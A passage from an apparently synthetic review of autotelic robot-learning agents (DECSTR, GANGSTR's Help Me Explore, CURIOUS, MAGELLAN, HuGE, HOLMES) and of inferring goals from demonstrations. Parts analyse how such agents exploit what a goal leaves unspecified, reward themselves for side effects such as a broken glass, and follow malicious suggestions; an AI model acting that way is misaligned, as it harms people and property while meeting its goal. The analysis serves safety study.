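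Designers also decide when each predicate applies. Akakzia (2022) points out in *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* that sensor data alone doesn't determine how near two blocks must be to count as close. "Above" is also hard to define. An appendix to the DECSTR paper describes the test for it as a comparison of the blocks' heights. Under that rule, the blue block in the example would also be above the green one, which stands beside the stack. The paper's example doesn't count the blue block as above the green one, so the real test must also check that one block is over the other. An agent trained on the rule as written would practise a different relation that is also called "above".

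Akakzia suggests that people could teach an agent these concepts through guessing games. A person thinks of a scene and gives a hint, the agent guesses the scene, and the person gives another hint if the guess is wrong. Akakzia proposed this as future work and did not test it.

### DECSTR learns skills first and words later

DECSTR starts out knowing nothing about which configurations are possible. It moves its arm, and whatever configuration an episode ends in joins the list of goals it may choose. The agent sorts these goals into five equal groups by when it discovered them, because easy configurations tend to turn up first. In a tenth of its episodes it tests itself. For each group *i* it tracks its recent success rate Cᵢ and its learning progress LPᵢ, the difference in success between the older and newer halves of its last 1,800 tests. It then picks a group with probability

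Pᵢ = (1 − Cᵢ) |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ) |LPⱼ|

If success has risen by ten percentage points in two groups of goals, to 90 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other, the agent will pick the weaker group six times as often. Because it uses the absolute value of the change in success, the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

Language plays no part in this phase, but the partner did arrange the scene, so Sigaud and colleagues slightly overstate when they conclude that DECSTR leaves no room for social tutoring while it learns its skills. From the 100th round of training (about 240,000 episodes in), the partner set out a stack of two blocks in 21 per cent of episodes and a stack of three in 9 per cent, and half the time it put a block in the gripper. Agents without this help did significantly worse. By the 100th round, the agents had already found all 35 configurations by themselves,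 so the prepared scenes apparently helped them master hard goals rather than discover them. DECSTR eventually mastered all 35, reaching an average success rate of 95 per cent after about 1.24 million episodes.

The agent learns language only after this. It pursues goals as before, and the partner describes one relation that has changed, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". This produces 5,000 examples, each with a starting configuration, a sentence and a final configuration. A component called the language goal generator learns from these examples to propose final configurations that fit a sentence.

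The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network compresses each final configuration into 27 numbers, with some randomness added, and another reconstructs the configuration from those numbers, the starting configuration and the sentence. After training, the generator draws the 27 numbers at random instead, so it can produce different configurations that fit the same sentence.

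"Put red close to green" determines only one of the nine answers. The robot might push the two blocks together, build a pyramid or make a blue-green-red pile. On average, 16.7 configurations fit a given starting configuration and sentence, and the training examples contained only 3.4 of them. In the tests, 93 to 99 per cent of the generator's proposals fitted the sentence, and 100 draws covered 90 to 95 per cent of all the configurations that did. Some tests used sentences missing from the training data, such as "put green on top of red", but these were a mild challenge because the data included "put green above red".

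DECSTR carried out 89 per cent of the partner's instructions at the first attempt, and 99 per cent when it could draw another configuration after each failure, up to five attempts in all. It could also follow logical combinations of instructions, because each sentence corresponds to a set of goals. "And" takes the overlap of two sets, "or" merges them, and "not" takes every known goal outside a set. DECSTR succeeded on 74 per cent of these combinations at the first attempt and 94 per cent within five.

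Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that used the 102 sentences directly as goals, much like IMAGINE without imagination. That agent never learned to stack, and its success rate stayed at 76 per cent however many attempts it had. But according to the paper, it trained for 14,000 episodes, a tiny fraction of DECSTR's training. Unless that figure is a misprint, lack of practice may explain part of the difference.

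In another comparison, the agent's goals were target coordinates for each block instead of predicates. This agent learned faster, reaching 95 per cent success in about 708,000 episodes, but a language generator trained on its goals found at most 6 per cent of the arrangements that fit a sentence. The predicates were useful for connecting the robot's goals to sentences, but it evidently didn't need them to learn to move blocks.

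A partner who teaches DECSTR words is therefore labelling goals that the agent already has. The generator learns these labels in about two minutes on a single processor, whereas the agent needs about three days on 24 processors to learn the skills. But new labels don't change what the agent has practised. A person who says "put red close to green" chooses only one relation, and the generator sets the other eight, so the resulting goal may well be a tower.

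### GANGSTR's map and the Help Me Explore protocol

In GANGSTR, the partner makes suggestions during training. The agent has no language, so Akakzia and colleagues let the partner express them as configurations, which the agent can interpret immediately.

As GANGSTR explores arrangements of five blocks, it builds a map of the configurations it has discovered. Two configurations are linked if the agent can get from one to the other by moving a single block. Each link has an estimated success rate, which starts at 0.5 and changes slightly after every attempt. The agent estimates the success rate of a longer route by multiplying the rates along it, so three moves at 0.9 give about 0.73. During training it tries both short routes and routes with high estimated success, and in tests it takes the route with the highest estimate.

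The map can grow to more than half a million links, too many for the agent to try each one often, so it pools its results for moves that differ only in the colours of the blocks. Agents that planned with the map did more than 45 per cent better than agents that went straight for the final goal.

The Help Me Explore protocol (HME) works as follows.

1. The agent moves at random until it has discovered some easy configurations, such as two blocks close together.
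2. From then on, some episodes are social and the rest are solo. The researchers set the proportion.
3. In a social episode, the partner compares everything the agent has discovered with its own complete map. It looks for a familiar configuration that is one move away from an unfamiliar one, and suggests the familiar one. This is the frontier goal, for example a stack of three.
4. If the agent reaches the frontier goal, the partner suggests the unfamiliar neighbour, called the beyond goal. Here that would be a stack of four.
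5. If the agent fails to reach the beyond goal, it stores the pair in a separate memory.
6. In half of its solo episodes, the agent draws a stored pair and attempts the two goals in order, as if the partner were there. In the other half, it picks any configuration it has discovered, all with equal probability.
7. Once no familiar configuration has an unfamiliar neighbour, the partner has nothing left to suggest and stops.

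Suggesting goals the agent can already reach solves a problem with choosing goals by learning progress. An agent that has mastered stacking three blocks is no longer improving at it, so a rule based on learning progress steers it to other goals. But once the agent has built a stack of three, it needs only one more block to make a stack of four. Akakzia and colleagues tested one agent that chose goals by learning progress and another that chose the goals whose difficulty it was least sure of. The agent that chose by uncertainty did no better than picking at random. The one that chose by learning progress did better than that, with the help of goal categories the researchers had defined by hand, but did worse than agents that had a partner in just 0.2 per cent of episodes.

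### How many suggestions the agent needed

The main experiment varied the share of social episodes from none to all, with five runs per condition. At test time, the agents had to build configurations from eleven families, including stacks, pyramids and combinations of the two. Every group with a partner outperformed the solo agents by more than 30 per cent. The difference was already significant when 0.1 per cent of episodes were social, and at 0.2 per cent the agents discovered all eleven families. Agents with 5 or 20 per cent social episodes learned faster than agents that followed suggestions all the time. At 20 per cent, the partner ran out of suggestions about 30 per cent of the way through training.

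Solo agents never discovered stacks of four or five. They found some other hard arrangements by chance, such as two separate stacks of two, but couldn't build them reliably. Agents with a partner began to master these only after the suggestions started, so the partner was also helping them repeat what they had once done by chance.

So few suggestions were enough because the agents kept a memory of failed pairs and rehearsed them. When the researchers removed this memory, 0.2 per cent was no longer enough. At 20 per cent the agents still reached top performance, but more slowly.

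Akakzia and colleagues tested their agent on eleven families containing 765 configurations, about 1 per cent of the 70,000 or so that are possible, and picked these families partly because people can describe them easily. The tests therefore don't establish their claim that 0.2 per cent was enough to master all possible configurations.

Akakzia later repeated the experiment with a learner that decides for itself when to ask for help. The probability of asking is

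f = exp(−β × average learning progress over all known goals)

so the agent asks more often when it has stopped improving. If β is 50, average progress of 0.05 gives an 8 per cent chance of asking, while progress of 0.01 gives 61 per cent. Different values of β led to different shares of social episodes. This version has ten test families and an extra predicate, "on table". The partner worked from a map of 321 goals, and Akakzia also checked the agents against a wider map of 12,666. In the table, coverage is the share of the goals on a map that the agent had reached by the end of training. Akakzia equates 0.5 per cent with 1,200 episodes, and the other episode counts scale from that.

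| Social episodes | Approximate number | Success on test goals | Coverage of the partner's map | Coverage of the wider map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 87% | 66% | 19% |
| 7% | 17,000 | 93% | 97% | 20% |
| 52% | 124,000 | 92% | 99% | 21% |
| 100% | 240,000 | 81% | 22% | 36% |

Most of the benefit arrives by 7 per cent, and making about seven times as many suggestions adds almost nothing. The last row is harder to interpret because only for that agent did the partner draw its suggestions from the wider map, which is about 40 times the size of the other. This explains why the agent covered so little of the small map and so much of the large one. It may also explain the lower success rate, since the same number of episodes was spread over many more goals. The earlier finding that constant suggestions slowed learning is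 better evidence against them. A plausible reason is that an agent that is always at its frontier has little time to consolidate what it has partly learned.

A moderate share of suggestions isn't always best. In another of Akakzia's experiments, a script suggested goals from across the goal space, regardless of what the agent could do. When the task was to move a block to a target position, success rose from 63 per cent with no suggestions to 89 per cent at a 20 per cent share, and to 99 per cent at both 50 and 100 per cent. Agents without suggestions had mostly practised with the block on the table, because they rarely lifted it by chance. When the task was to turn an egg-shaped object in a robotic hand, suggestions made no significant difference, since almost any finger movement turns it. The tests used the script's own goals, which favoured agents that had trained on them. Still, judging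 by these two tasks, a partner's suggestions seem to matter most when the agent is unlikely to find the goals alone.

Letting the learner decide when to ask had little effect on overall success. Agents that asked at random, in roughly 7 to 9 per cent of episodes, succeeded 91 or 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for agents that asked when they had stopped improving.

The two coverage columns matter more than the success rates for anyone hoping to keep an agent's goals within bounds. Agents with 52 per cent social episodes reached about 2,700 goals on the wider map. The partner's own map had only 321, so the partner could never have suggested at least 2,300 of the goals they reached. Even without a partner, agents reached nearly 1,800. The suggestions helped agents reach new goals but did not confine them to the goals on the partner's map.

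### How much this resembles guided play

Like guided play, HME alternates between the learner's own choices and a partner's suggestions. The later version also lets the learner start the exchange. But the learner has no say in what the partner suggests and can't refuse a suggestion.

The bigger difference is that the partner knew more than a parent does. Its map came from a program that moved imaginary blocks around a grid, one at a time, and recorded every resulting arrangement. The partner also had an exact list of everything the agent had reached. It could therefore find a goal in the zone of proximal development, just beyond what the learner can do alone, by comparing two lists. A parent has to judge what a child can do from a few attempts, and can't see all the next steps.

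People would also struggle to suggest goals fast enough. The agents in the later experiment trained for 20 hours, so 1,200 social episodes amount to one a minute without a break. The 7 per cent share, which gave the best results, is about 14 a minute. Each suggestion requires 35 yes-or-no answers. Akakzia acknowledges that 1,200 episodes is still a lot and that specifying full configurations would be hard for a person. One remedy would be to let people give only the answers they care about. Another would be to add a language generator like DECSTR's, so that a person could say "build a pyramid". Going by DECSTR's results, this would make suggesting goals easier but leave more of each goal for the agent to fill in.

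The scripted partner never made mistakes because its map contained only achievable goals. A person might ask for something impossible, such as two blocks balanced side by side on top of one. The agent would fail, store the pair and keep returning to it, since the published procedure has no step for discarding stored pairs. Half of all solo episodes are spent rehearsing these pairs, so a handful of bad suggestions could use up a lot of practice. Careless or malicious suggestions, like good ones, can continue to affect what the agent practises long after the partner has gone.

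### What the predicates rule out and what they miss

Fixed predicates guarantee that DECSTR will never set itself the goal of throwing a block at the window, however long it trains, because it can't represent that goal. IMAGINE's vocabulary couldn't offer this guarantee. DECSTR's list of goals is also short enough for a person to check. A ban on stacks of three removes six of the 35 goals and leaves 29 that comply. With 70,000 configurations, a program would have to do the checking, but it could still go through all of them. Agents that write their goals in ordinary sentences have no closed list to check.

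But the guarantee covers only what the agent aims for. If a drinking glass stands among the blocks and the arm sweeps it off the table while putting red on blue, all nine answers still match the goal and the agent gets its full reward. It will reinforce the movement that broke the glass along with the rest.

DECSTR's results show that an agent readily exploits whatever its goal leaves unspecified. Compared with the agent that aimed for exact coordinates, DECSTR moved the blocks 26 centimetres less and finished 13 steps sooner, because it chose the easiest arrangement that satisfied the goal's predicates. On an otherwise empty table, that arrangement was also the least disruptive, but the same tendency would lead the agent to break the glass if the quickest route went through it.

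An agent that relies on fixed predicates can also count an accident as a success. If the only predicates are "close" and "above", a block that has fallen to the floor, far from the others, has the same predicate values as a block standing alone on the table. The agent can therefore achieve the goal of having all the blocks apart by knocking one off the table. This is an inference from the predicates' definitions, not a reported failure.

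The later version's "on table" predicate would let the agent tell the two cases apart, but it would also let the agent pursue the fall as a goal. The agent uses the same predicates to describe the scene and to set its goals, and it can choose any configuration in which an episode has ended. Once an episode has ended with the red block on the floor, the agent can choose "red neither on the table nor above another block" as a goal. Similarly, a predicate for "glass upright" would let the robot notice when the glass had fallen over, but would also let it decide to knock the glass over.

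A designer could avoid this by reserving some predicates for monitoring and keeping them out of the goal space. The agent would then need a penalty for violating them, because its ordinary reward depends only on the goal. Akakzia discusses constrained reinforcement learning, which adds such penalties to the reward and adjusts their weight during training, but someone still has to express each constraint mathematically. People can often recognise unwanted behaviour but can't say in advance which features define it. Some side effects will therefore have no predicate until somebody has seen them happen.

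## How feedback changes which goals the agent practises

Fixed predicates determine which goals an agent can set but not how often it sets each one. A robot that can represent thousands of arrangements will spend most of its time on the ones its sampling rule favours. People can try to change which goals it practises most by approving of some results and disapproving of others, but the size of the effect depends on the sampling rule.

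### Sampling by learning progress

Many autotelic agents favour goals on which their success rate is changing, as DECSTR does. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used a simpler version of this rule to train a simulated robot arm with two cubes in front of it and no social partner. They gave the arm four kinds of goal, which they call modules: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. The arm picks a module and then a random target within it. With N modules, the probability of picking module *i* is

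pᵢ = ε × 1/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|

Here ε is the uniform share, the fraction of choices that ignore learning progress. CURIOUS sets it to 0.4. The agent measures its progress by spending a tenth of its episodes testing itself on modules picked at random. LPᵢ is its success rate over the last 300 tests of module *i* minus its rate over the 300 before.

Progress is close to zero for modules the agent has mastered and for those still far too hard, so the agent mostly practises the ones in between. In all five runs that Colas and colleagues plot, the arm learned to reach first and to push second, but the order of the other two modules varied. A few lucky successes on one module raised its measured progress, which led the arm to practise it more and succeed more often.

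The uniform share keeps the agent returning to goals on which it is making no progress. Without it, the agent wouldn't find out that a goal that was once too hard had become learnable. But these checks take time. In one experiment, Colas and colleagues added seven impossible modules, in which the arm had to push cubes that moved randomly beyond its reach. An agent that picked modules uniformly would spend 64 per cent of its episodes on them. CURIOUS avoided much of this waste, and its advantage over uniform picking grew with the number of impossible modules. But it still spends at least 29 per cent of its episodes on the impossible modules, because of the uniform share and the self-tests.

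As in DECSTR, the rule uses the absolute value of progress, so the agent also practises a module more when its success rate is falling. Colas and colleagues tested this by shifting where the arm perceived one of the cubes. The shift was as large as the margin of error allowed for a successful push. Agents using the rule regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents that picked modules uniformly took 78,000.

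Choosing goals by absolute learning progress helps a robot recover from a faulty sensor, but it would work against an owner who tries to discourage a goal by making it fail. Suppose the robot likes to push blocks off the table, and the owner starts catching them. The robot's success rate drops, its absolute progress rises, and it tries to push blocks off more often. The extra practice ends only when both sets of 300 tests used to measure progress contain only failures. With four modules and a tenth of all episodes spent on tests, that takes about 24,000 episodes.

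### How far disapproval can lower the odds

It would be more effective for the owner's disapproval to reduce the goal's weight in the sampling rule directly. Take a robot with four goals and a uniform share of 0.2. Its success rates have recently changed by 8, 5, 3 and 4 percentage points, so the last goal, pushing a block off the table, holds one fifth of the total progress. The robot picks that goal with probability

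0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.21

The table shows how often the agent picks each goal if the owner does nothing, if disapproval sets the unwanted goal's progress weight to zero, and if someone takes that goal off the list.

| Goal | Recent change in success | No feedback | Progress weight set to zero | Goal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 8 points | 37% | 45% | 47% |
| Line up the blocks | 5 points | 25% | 30% | 32% |
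| Build a pyramid | 3 points | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| Push a block off the table | 4 points | 21% | 5% | 0% |

Halving the weight, as milder disapproval might, would lower the last figure from 21 to 14 per cent. Even the strongest disapproval can't lower it below 5 per cent, because the weights don't affect the uniform share. If the robot also spends a tenth of its episodes on random self-tests, as CURIOUS does, the minimum rises to 7 per cent. The agent stores these tests in memory and learns from them like any other episode.

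Feedback on the weights can therefore make the robot less likely to practise a goal, but only removing the goal from the list rules it out. Setting the uniform share to zero would stop the robot from choosing goals regardless of their weights, but it would then neglect every goal on which it had stopped progressing, including the ones its owner wants.

Removal also has to cover what the agent learns from stored experience, as with hindsight relabelling. CURIOUS uses the same probabilities to fill its training batches. If a module has a probability of 0.6, about 60 per cent of each batch goes to it, including episodes in which the arm was pursuing a different goal.

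### Predicting progress over thousands of sentences

An agent can test itself on four modules, but not on every sentence it might adopt as a goal. Designers used to deal with this by sorting goals into categories by hand and measuring the agent's progress in each. *MAGELLAN* (2025) replaces the categories with a prediction of the agent's progress on each goal.

The agent is a small language model that acts in Little-Zoo, a text version of the Playground world in which IMAGINE learned. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. "Grow lion", for example, is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent needs water to grow the plants at the bottom of the food chain. The researchers supplied the goals, typically 25,000, and the agent chose among them without a social partner. Four fifths of the goals were impossible, and only one in a thousand involved growing a carnivore.

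A second copy of the language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it estimates C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve goal *g*. Both train on the outcomes of recent episodes. The system keeps older versions of the estimator, and calculates learning progress by comparing the current one with an earlier one:

|LP(g)| = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The language model gives related sentences similar internal representations, so an outcome on one goal also changes the estimates for related goals. This lets the agent estimate its progress on goals it has never attempted, without using any episodes for testing. It then draws goals in proportion to their estimated progress, except for a share drawn uniformly at random, which falls from 1 to 0.2 during training.

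Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made categories to reach 90 per cent success on every kind of achievable goal. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. An agent with hand-made categories learned faster than MAGELLAN because one of its categories contained all the impossible goals, so it could dismiss them together. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for tracking goals separately, although MAGELLAN's error on carnivores was 0.30. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and the paper advises against extending the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

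With 25,000 goals, disapproval could almost eliminate a single goal, because a uniform share of 0.2 would select it only about once in 125,000 episodes. But people usually object to kinds of outcome rather than to single goals. If 1 per cent of the goals describe something unacceptable, the uniform share will select one of them about 1,000 times in 500,000 episodes, even if their progress weights are all zero.

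Estimating progress from similar goals could also lead an agent to choose goals that nobody has had a chance to judge. A household robot that is getting better at throwing a ball would probably predict progress on "throw the glass" too, and so be more likely to choose it. In principle, a similar estimator could learn to predict disapproval and extend it from "throw the glass" to "throw the vase". But it could just as easily extend that disapproval to "throw the ball". MAGELLAN's experiments involved no feedback from people, so they can't show which would happen.

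### Asking people which outcome is closer

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) presents Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method in which a robot chooses its own intermediate goals and feedback from real people influences which ones it chooses. People also set the final target, so the robot is only partly autotelic.

The method repeats five steps.

1. A person sees two situations the robot has reached and says which is closer to the target.
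2. A network called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate f(s, g), the distance from any situation *s* to the target *g*.
3. The robot draws an intermediate goal, or "breadcrumb", from the situations it has already reached, favouring those with a short estimated distance.
4. It goes there and then acts at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
5. It relabels the whole path with the situations it reached and learns to repeat the movements that led to each of them.

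The probability of drawing situation *s* in step 3 is

p(s | g) = exp(−α f(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α f(s′, g))

where the sum runs over all the situations reached so far. The number α determines how much the robot relies on the goal selector. At zero, every situation is equally likely. If α times the estimated distance is 5 units greater for one situation than for another, the robot draws it about 148 times less often. Unlike the rule in CURIOUS, this one has no fixed minimum, so feedback can make a goal extremely rare. But the probability never reaches zero.

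For their largest test with people, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 non-experts in 13 countries to guide a robot in a simulated kitchen. They suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. At that rate, the 2,678 comparisons they collected took less than three hours of human attention. Commenting on a tenth of IMAGINE's episodes would take roughly 28 hours.

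The robot did better with these answers than with answers from a script or with 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take the second result as a sign that more varied feedback does no harm. But the crowd also gave about 1,000 more answers than the four people did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

People also guided a physical robot. It learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 comparisons over 6 hours. In both cases it started with five demonstrations.

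Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks, using a script instead of a person to answer the questions. HuGE eventually matched a version that always knew the best situation to explore from, and it outperformed agents that sought novelty and agents that used the answers as a reward. It also needed about half as many answers as a method in which the supervisor directly picks the situation to explore from, because its goal selector can apply earlier answers to new situations.

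Adding errors to the script's answers slowed learning but didn't stop the robot from eventually succeeding, because people's judgements affect only where the robot explores, while its policy learns from what actually happened. An agent that treats the same judgements as rewards may settle on behaviour that scores well only because the judgements are wrong.

Keeping feedback separate from policy training protects the robot from bad feedback, but it also limits what good feedback can prevent. If the kitchen robot knocks over a kettle, people may judge the result far from the target, and the robot will then rarely return to that situation on purpose. However, hindsight relabelling still trains the policy on the movements that knocked the kettle over.

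People were also asked to judge how close a state was to the target, not whether it was acceptable. If the target is an open cupboard, an open cupboard with a broken cup in front of it is closer than a closed cupboard and an intact cup, so an annotator who answers correctly will send the robot back to the state with the broken cup.

### Scoring groups of discoveries

People without a target in mind can't say which of two results is closer to it, but they may still know what interests them. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) introduces HOLMES, a system built for this situation. It explores Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life in which simple local rules produce patterns, some of them resembling living creatures.

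HOLMES sets itself the goal of producing a pattern with certain features. It finds the earlier experiment whose result was closest to that goal, changes the settings slightly and runs Lenia again. It also learns which features to use. When one set of features stops improving, HOLMES splits the patterns into two groups and learns a separate set for each.

After each split, exploration can pause so a user can score the groups. HOLMES then favours groups with higher scores when it chooses where to set its next goal. The user asks for more patterns of one kind and leaves HOLMES to find them, without proposing any particular pattern. This is closer than HuGE to shaping the interests of an autotelic agent.

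In the experiments, a program played the user. It scored each group of patterns by how many were of the preferred kind, which was either compact and creature-like or a spreading texture such as stripes or spirals. The program intervened 11 times and gave about six scores each time, so roughly 66 scores guided a search of 5,000 experiments. HOLMES found a greater variety of the preferred patterns with this guidance than without it. A human evaluator's only role was to help choose the measures of variety.

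These results suggest that very little feedback can redirect a search, but the simulated user counted every pattern in a group. Etcheverry and colleagues imagine a person glancing at a few representative images and clicking on a score. Someone who sees only a few images could easily miss a rare, unwanted kind of pattern.

A user can also only choose between groups that HOLMES has already formed. If wanted and unwanted patterns fall into the same group, raising that group's score encourages both. Later splits may separate them, but HOLMES never redraws existing boundaries. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

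### Objecting to a movement or to a goal

In HuGE and HOLMES, people answer narrow questions, so it is always clear what their answers refer to. Ordinary feedback is more ambiguous. Suppose a household robot drops a glass on the way to the sink and its owner says "no". The owner probably objects to how the robot held the glass, not to its attempt to clear the table. If the robot treats the "no" as feedback on its action, it will change its policy and grip the next glass more firmly. But it could also treat the "no" as feedback on its choice of goal, and then it would change its goal sampling and clear the table less often.

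Now suppose the robot is throwing the glass across the kitchen. This time the owner objects to the goal. A robot that treats the objection as feedback on its action may look for a better way to throw glasses. Similarly, an owner who praises a skilful movement may encourage the robot to repeat an outcome nobody needs.

Sigaud and colleagues list feedback on goal selection, rather than on actions alone, among the questions that teachable agents would raise. The timing of feedback could sometimes show whether a person is objecting to the goal or to the action. IMAGINE announces its goal before it moves, so an objection then can only be about the goal. Once the robot is moving, it would have to ask or infer which one the person meant.

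Restricting people to feedback on outcomes removes the ambiguity but also prevents them from correcting dangerous movements. Someone comparing two final situations sees the same cup on the shelf whether the arm placed it there slowly or swung it past somebody's face.

### Obeying suggestions or weighing them

People can directly influence an agent's choice of goal by suggesting one. GANGSTR follows every suggestion. Sigaud and colleagues call for arbitration, in which an agent would weigh suggestions against its own goals. They expect this to give agents a kind of "personality" but don't specify how the weighing should work.

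An agent that always follows its partner's suggestions is limited by how good those suggestions are. In the HME experiments, even a faultless partner slowed the agent's learning when it made suggestions all the time.

Because the agent always obeys, GANGSTR also leaves part of teaching untested. In the study of children that the roadmap draws on, tutors had to interest children in the task, keep them working on it and prevent frustration. GANGSTR's partner did none of this because the agent never preferred anything else. The roadmap nevertheless describes the system as letting a partner regulate its motivation.

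An agent that weighed suggestions by learning progress would soon stop practising an impossible one, just as CURIOUS largely stopped practising with cubes beyond its reach. But it would also discount the most useful suggestions. The agent has often made no recent progress on the frontier and beyond goals that an HME partner suggests, so the rule in CURIOUS would give both little more than their uniform share, even though the partner knows more about these goals than the agent does.

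Alternatively, the agent could have a fixed level of trust, following its partner that share of the time and its own sampling rule otherwise. The next table applies this to the robot that pushes a block off the table in 21 per cent of episodes when left to itself. It shows how often the robot would do so if a malicious partner suggested it, and how often if a responsible partner asked it not to.

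| How often the robot follows its partner | Partner suggests pushing a block off | Partner asks it not to |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% |
| 80% of the time | 84% | 4% |
| 20% of the time | 37% | 17% |
| Never | 21% | 21% |

No level of trust works well in both cases. Lowering trust from 100 to 80 per cent gives little protection against the malicious partner and makes the responsible partner's request no longer binding. At 20 per cent, the robot resists bad suggestions better but largely ignores the request to stop.

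The difficulty arises because the agent uses one number for both kinds of request. It could instead weigh requests to adopt a goal but always comply with requests to drop one. A malicious partner could then stop the agent from doing useful work but would have less power to make it do harm. Responsible partners could always rule a goal out, although they could teach new goals less reliably.

An agent that can decline suggestions would have to tell people when it does, whatever rule it used to decide. Sigaud and colleagues point out that arbitration would need this kind of communication. If someone suggests a stack of three and the robot starts lining up blocks, the person can't tell whether it has refused, misunderstood or tried and failed. The person could reasonably repeat the suggestion, explain it or choose an easier one, but each response fits a different cause.

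## Demonstrations and inferring the goal the teacher intends

People can also teach a robot by showing it what to do. The robot sees a movement and a result, but it has to infer which of them the teacher cares about and how broadly the lesson applies. For example, when someone puts a red block on a blue one, the robot has to work out whether the colours matter.

### Copying a movement or adopting its goal

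*Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018; accepted for publication in 2013) uses terms from psychology to define several ways a learner can respond to a demonstration. In mimicry, the learner copies the movement without regard to its purpose. In imitation, it reproduces both the movement and the result. In emulation, it reproduces only the result and finds its own way to achieve it.

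Suppose the teacher lifts the red block over the green one and lowers it onto the blue one. A robot that mimics the teacher learns the path the block took, which no longer works once the blue block has moved. If the robot emulates the teacher instead, it adds the result, "red on blue", to its goals. It can then practise from any starting arrangement, use whatever grip suits its hand and keep improving after the teacher has left. But it must already have some skill, because it can't work out how to move from the result alone.

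Emulation also discards anything the movement was meant to convey, such as that a full cup should be carried slowly.

The goal can also leave out things that visibly happened. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) covers learning from a few demonstrations by inferring the intention behind them, and includes a survey that asked people to explain deliberately ambiguous video clips. In its worked example, a blue box moves out of the top right-hand corner and a red circle takes its place. One suggested explanation, "move the red circle to the top-right-corner", leaves out the box. A robot that also adopted moving the box as a goal would look for a box to move even when the corner was empty.

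### The probability of a goal

Bayes' rule tells the learner how strongly a demonstration *d* supports each possible goal *g*:

P(g | d) = P(d | g) P(g) / Σ P(d | g′) P(g′)

The prior P(g) is the probability of goal g before the demonstration, and P(d | g) is the probability that a teacher with that goal would give demonstration d. The sum runs over all the goals the learner considers.

In an example with three blocks, the learner considers two goals equally likely, "stack any two blocks" and "red on blue". The teacher puts red on blue. Three blocks allow six ordered pairs, so a teacher who wanted any stack and chose at random would show this one with probability 1/6. A teacher who wanted red on blue would show it with probability 1. The probability that the teacher wants red on blue is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

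| Situation | Chance of this demonstration if any stack will do | Probability that the goal is "red on blue" |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, equal priors | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| The same, but "any stack" is nine times as likely beforehand | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Two demonstrations, both red on blue, equal priors | 1/36 | 36/37 |
| One demonstration by a teacher who always avoids confusion, equal priors | 0 | 1 |

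In the last row, the teacher chooses examples with the learner in mind. If she wanted any stack, she would avoid red on blue, which suggests the narrow goal, and show one of the other five pairs. Since she showed red on blue, the learner can be certain that she wants that specific stack. One demonstration is enough only because the learner is considering just two goals. If the learner also considered "green on red" and the other specific pairs, the teacher would need to show at least two different stacks to convey the general goal.

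The certainty is justified only if the teacher is that careful. A careless teacher who wants any stack will show red on blue one time in six, and the learner will then be certain of the wrong goal. If she next puts green on red, the learner can't explain both demonstrations with either goal. A learner that allows a 10 per cent chance of carelessness gives the narrow goal a probability of about 98 per cent after the first demonstration, and can still switch to the general goal after the second.

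A robot that mistakes the general goal for the narrow one misses some useful practice, while one that makes the opposite mistake practises five stacks that nobody showed it. That is harmless with blocks, but mistaking "throw the ball" for "throw anything in the room" might not be. The formula makes this second kind of mistake less likely, because a general goal spreads its probability over many possible demonstrations. If the room contains 20 objects and the priors are equal, one throw of the ball gives the narrow goal a probability of 20/21. A strong prior in favour of general goals would cancel this protection, as the second row of the table shows.

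The same effect appears when goals are continuous and nobody can count the alternatives. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), the probability of a goal after a demonstration τ is proportional to

p(g) exp( Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g )

The sum is the reward the demonstration would earn under the goal, and Z_g reflects how much reward all possible behaviour would earn under the same goal. If almost any behaviour satisfies a goal, its Z_g is large, so a demonstration that satisfies the goal is weak evidence that the teacher intended it. Z_g is hard to calculate, so the method trains an approximation of the goal probabilities instead.

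### Pedagogical teachers and pragmatic learners

A teacher can make a demonstration clearer by choosing how to move as well as which example to show. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, analysed a grid of six squares with two possible destinations, X and Y, and an inner and an outer route to each. Someone who only wants to reach X has little or no reason to prefer either route, but someone who wants to show that X is the goal favours the outer one, because a person heading for Y would be less likely to take it.

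*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested whether artificial agents benefit from this kind of teaching. There were no human participants, and both teacher and learner were simulated robot arms that manipulated three blocks. They used the 35 goals from DECSTR and a policy design from GANGSTR.

Both agents infer goals using their own policies. In a world without randomness, the chance of a demonstration under goal *g* is the product of the chances of its actions:

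P(d | g) = π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The learner in effect calculates, for each of the 35 goals, how likely it would have been to move as demonstrated if it were pursuing that goal. Because it uses its own policy to do this, it needs no separate module for interpreting demonstrations, but a learner with a poor policy will also infer goals poorly.

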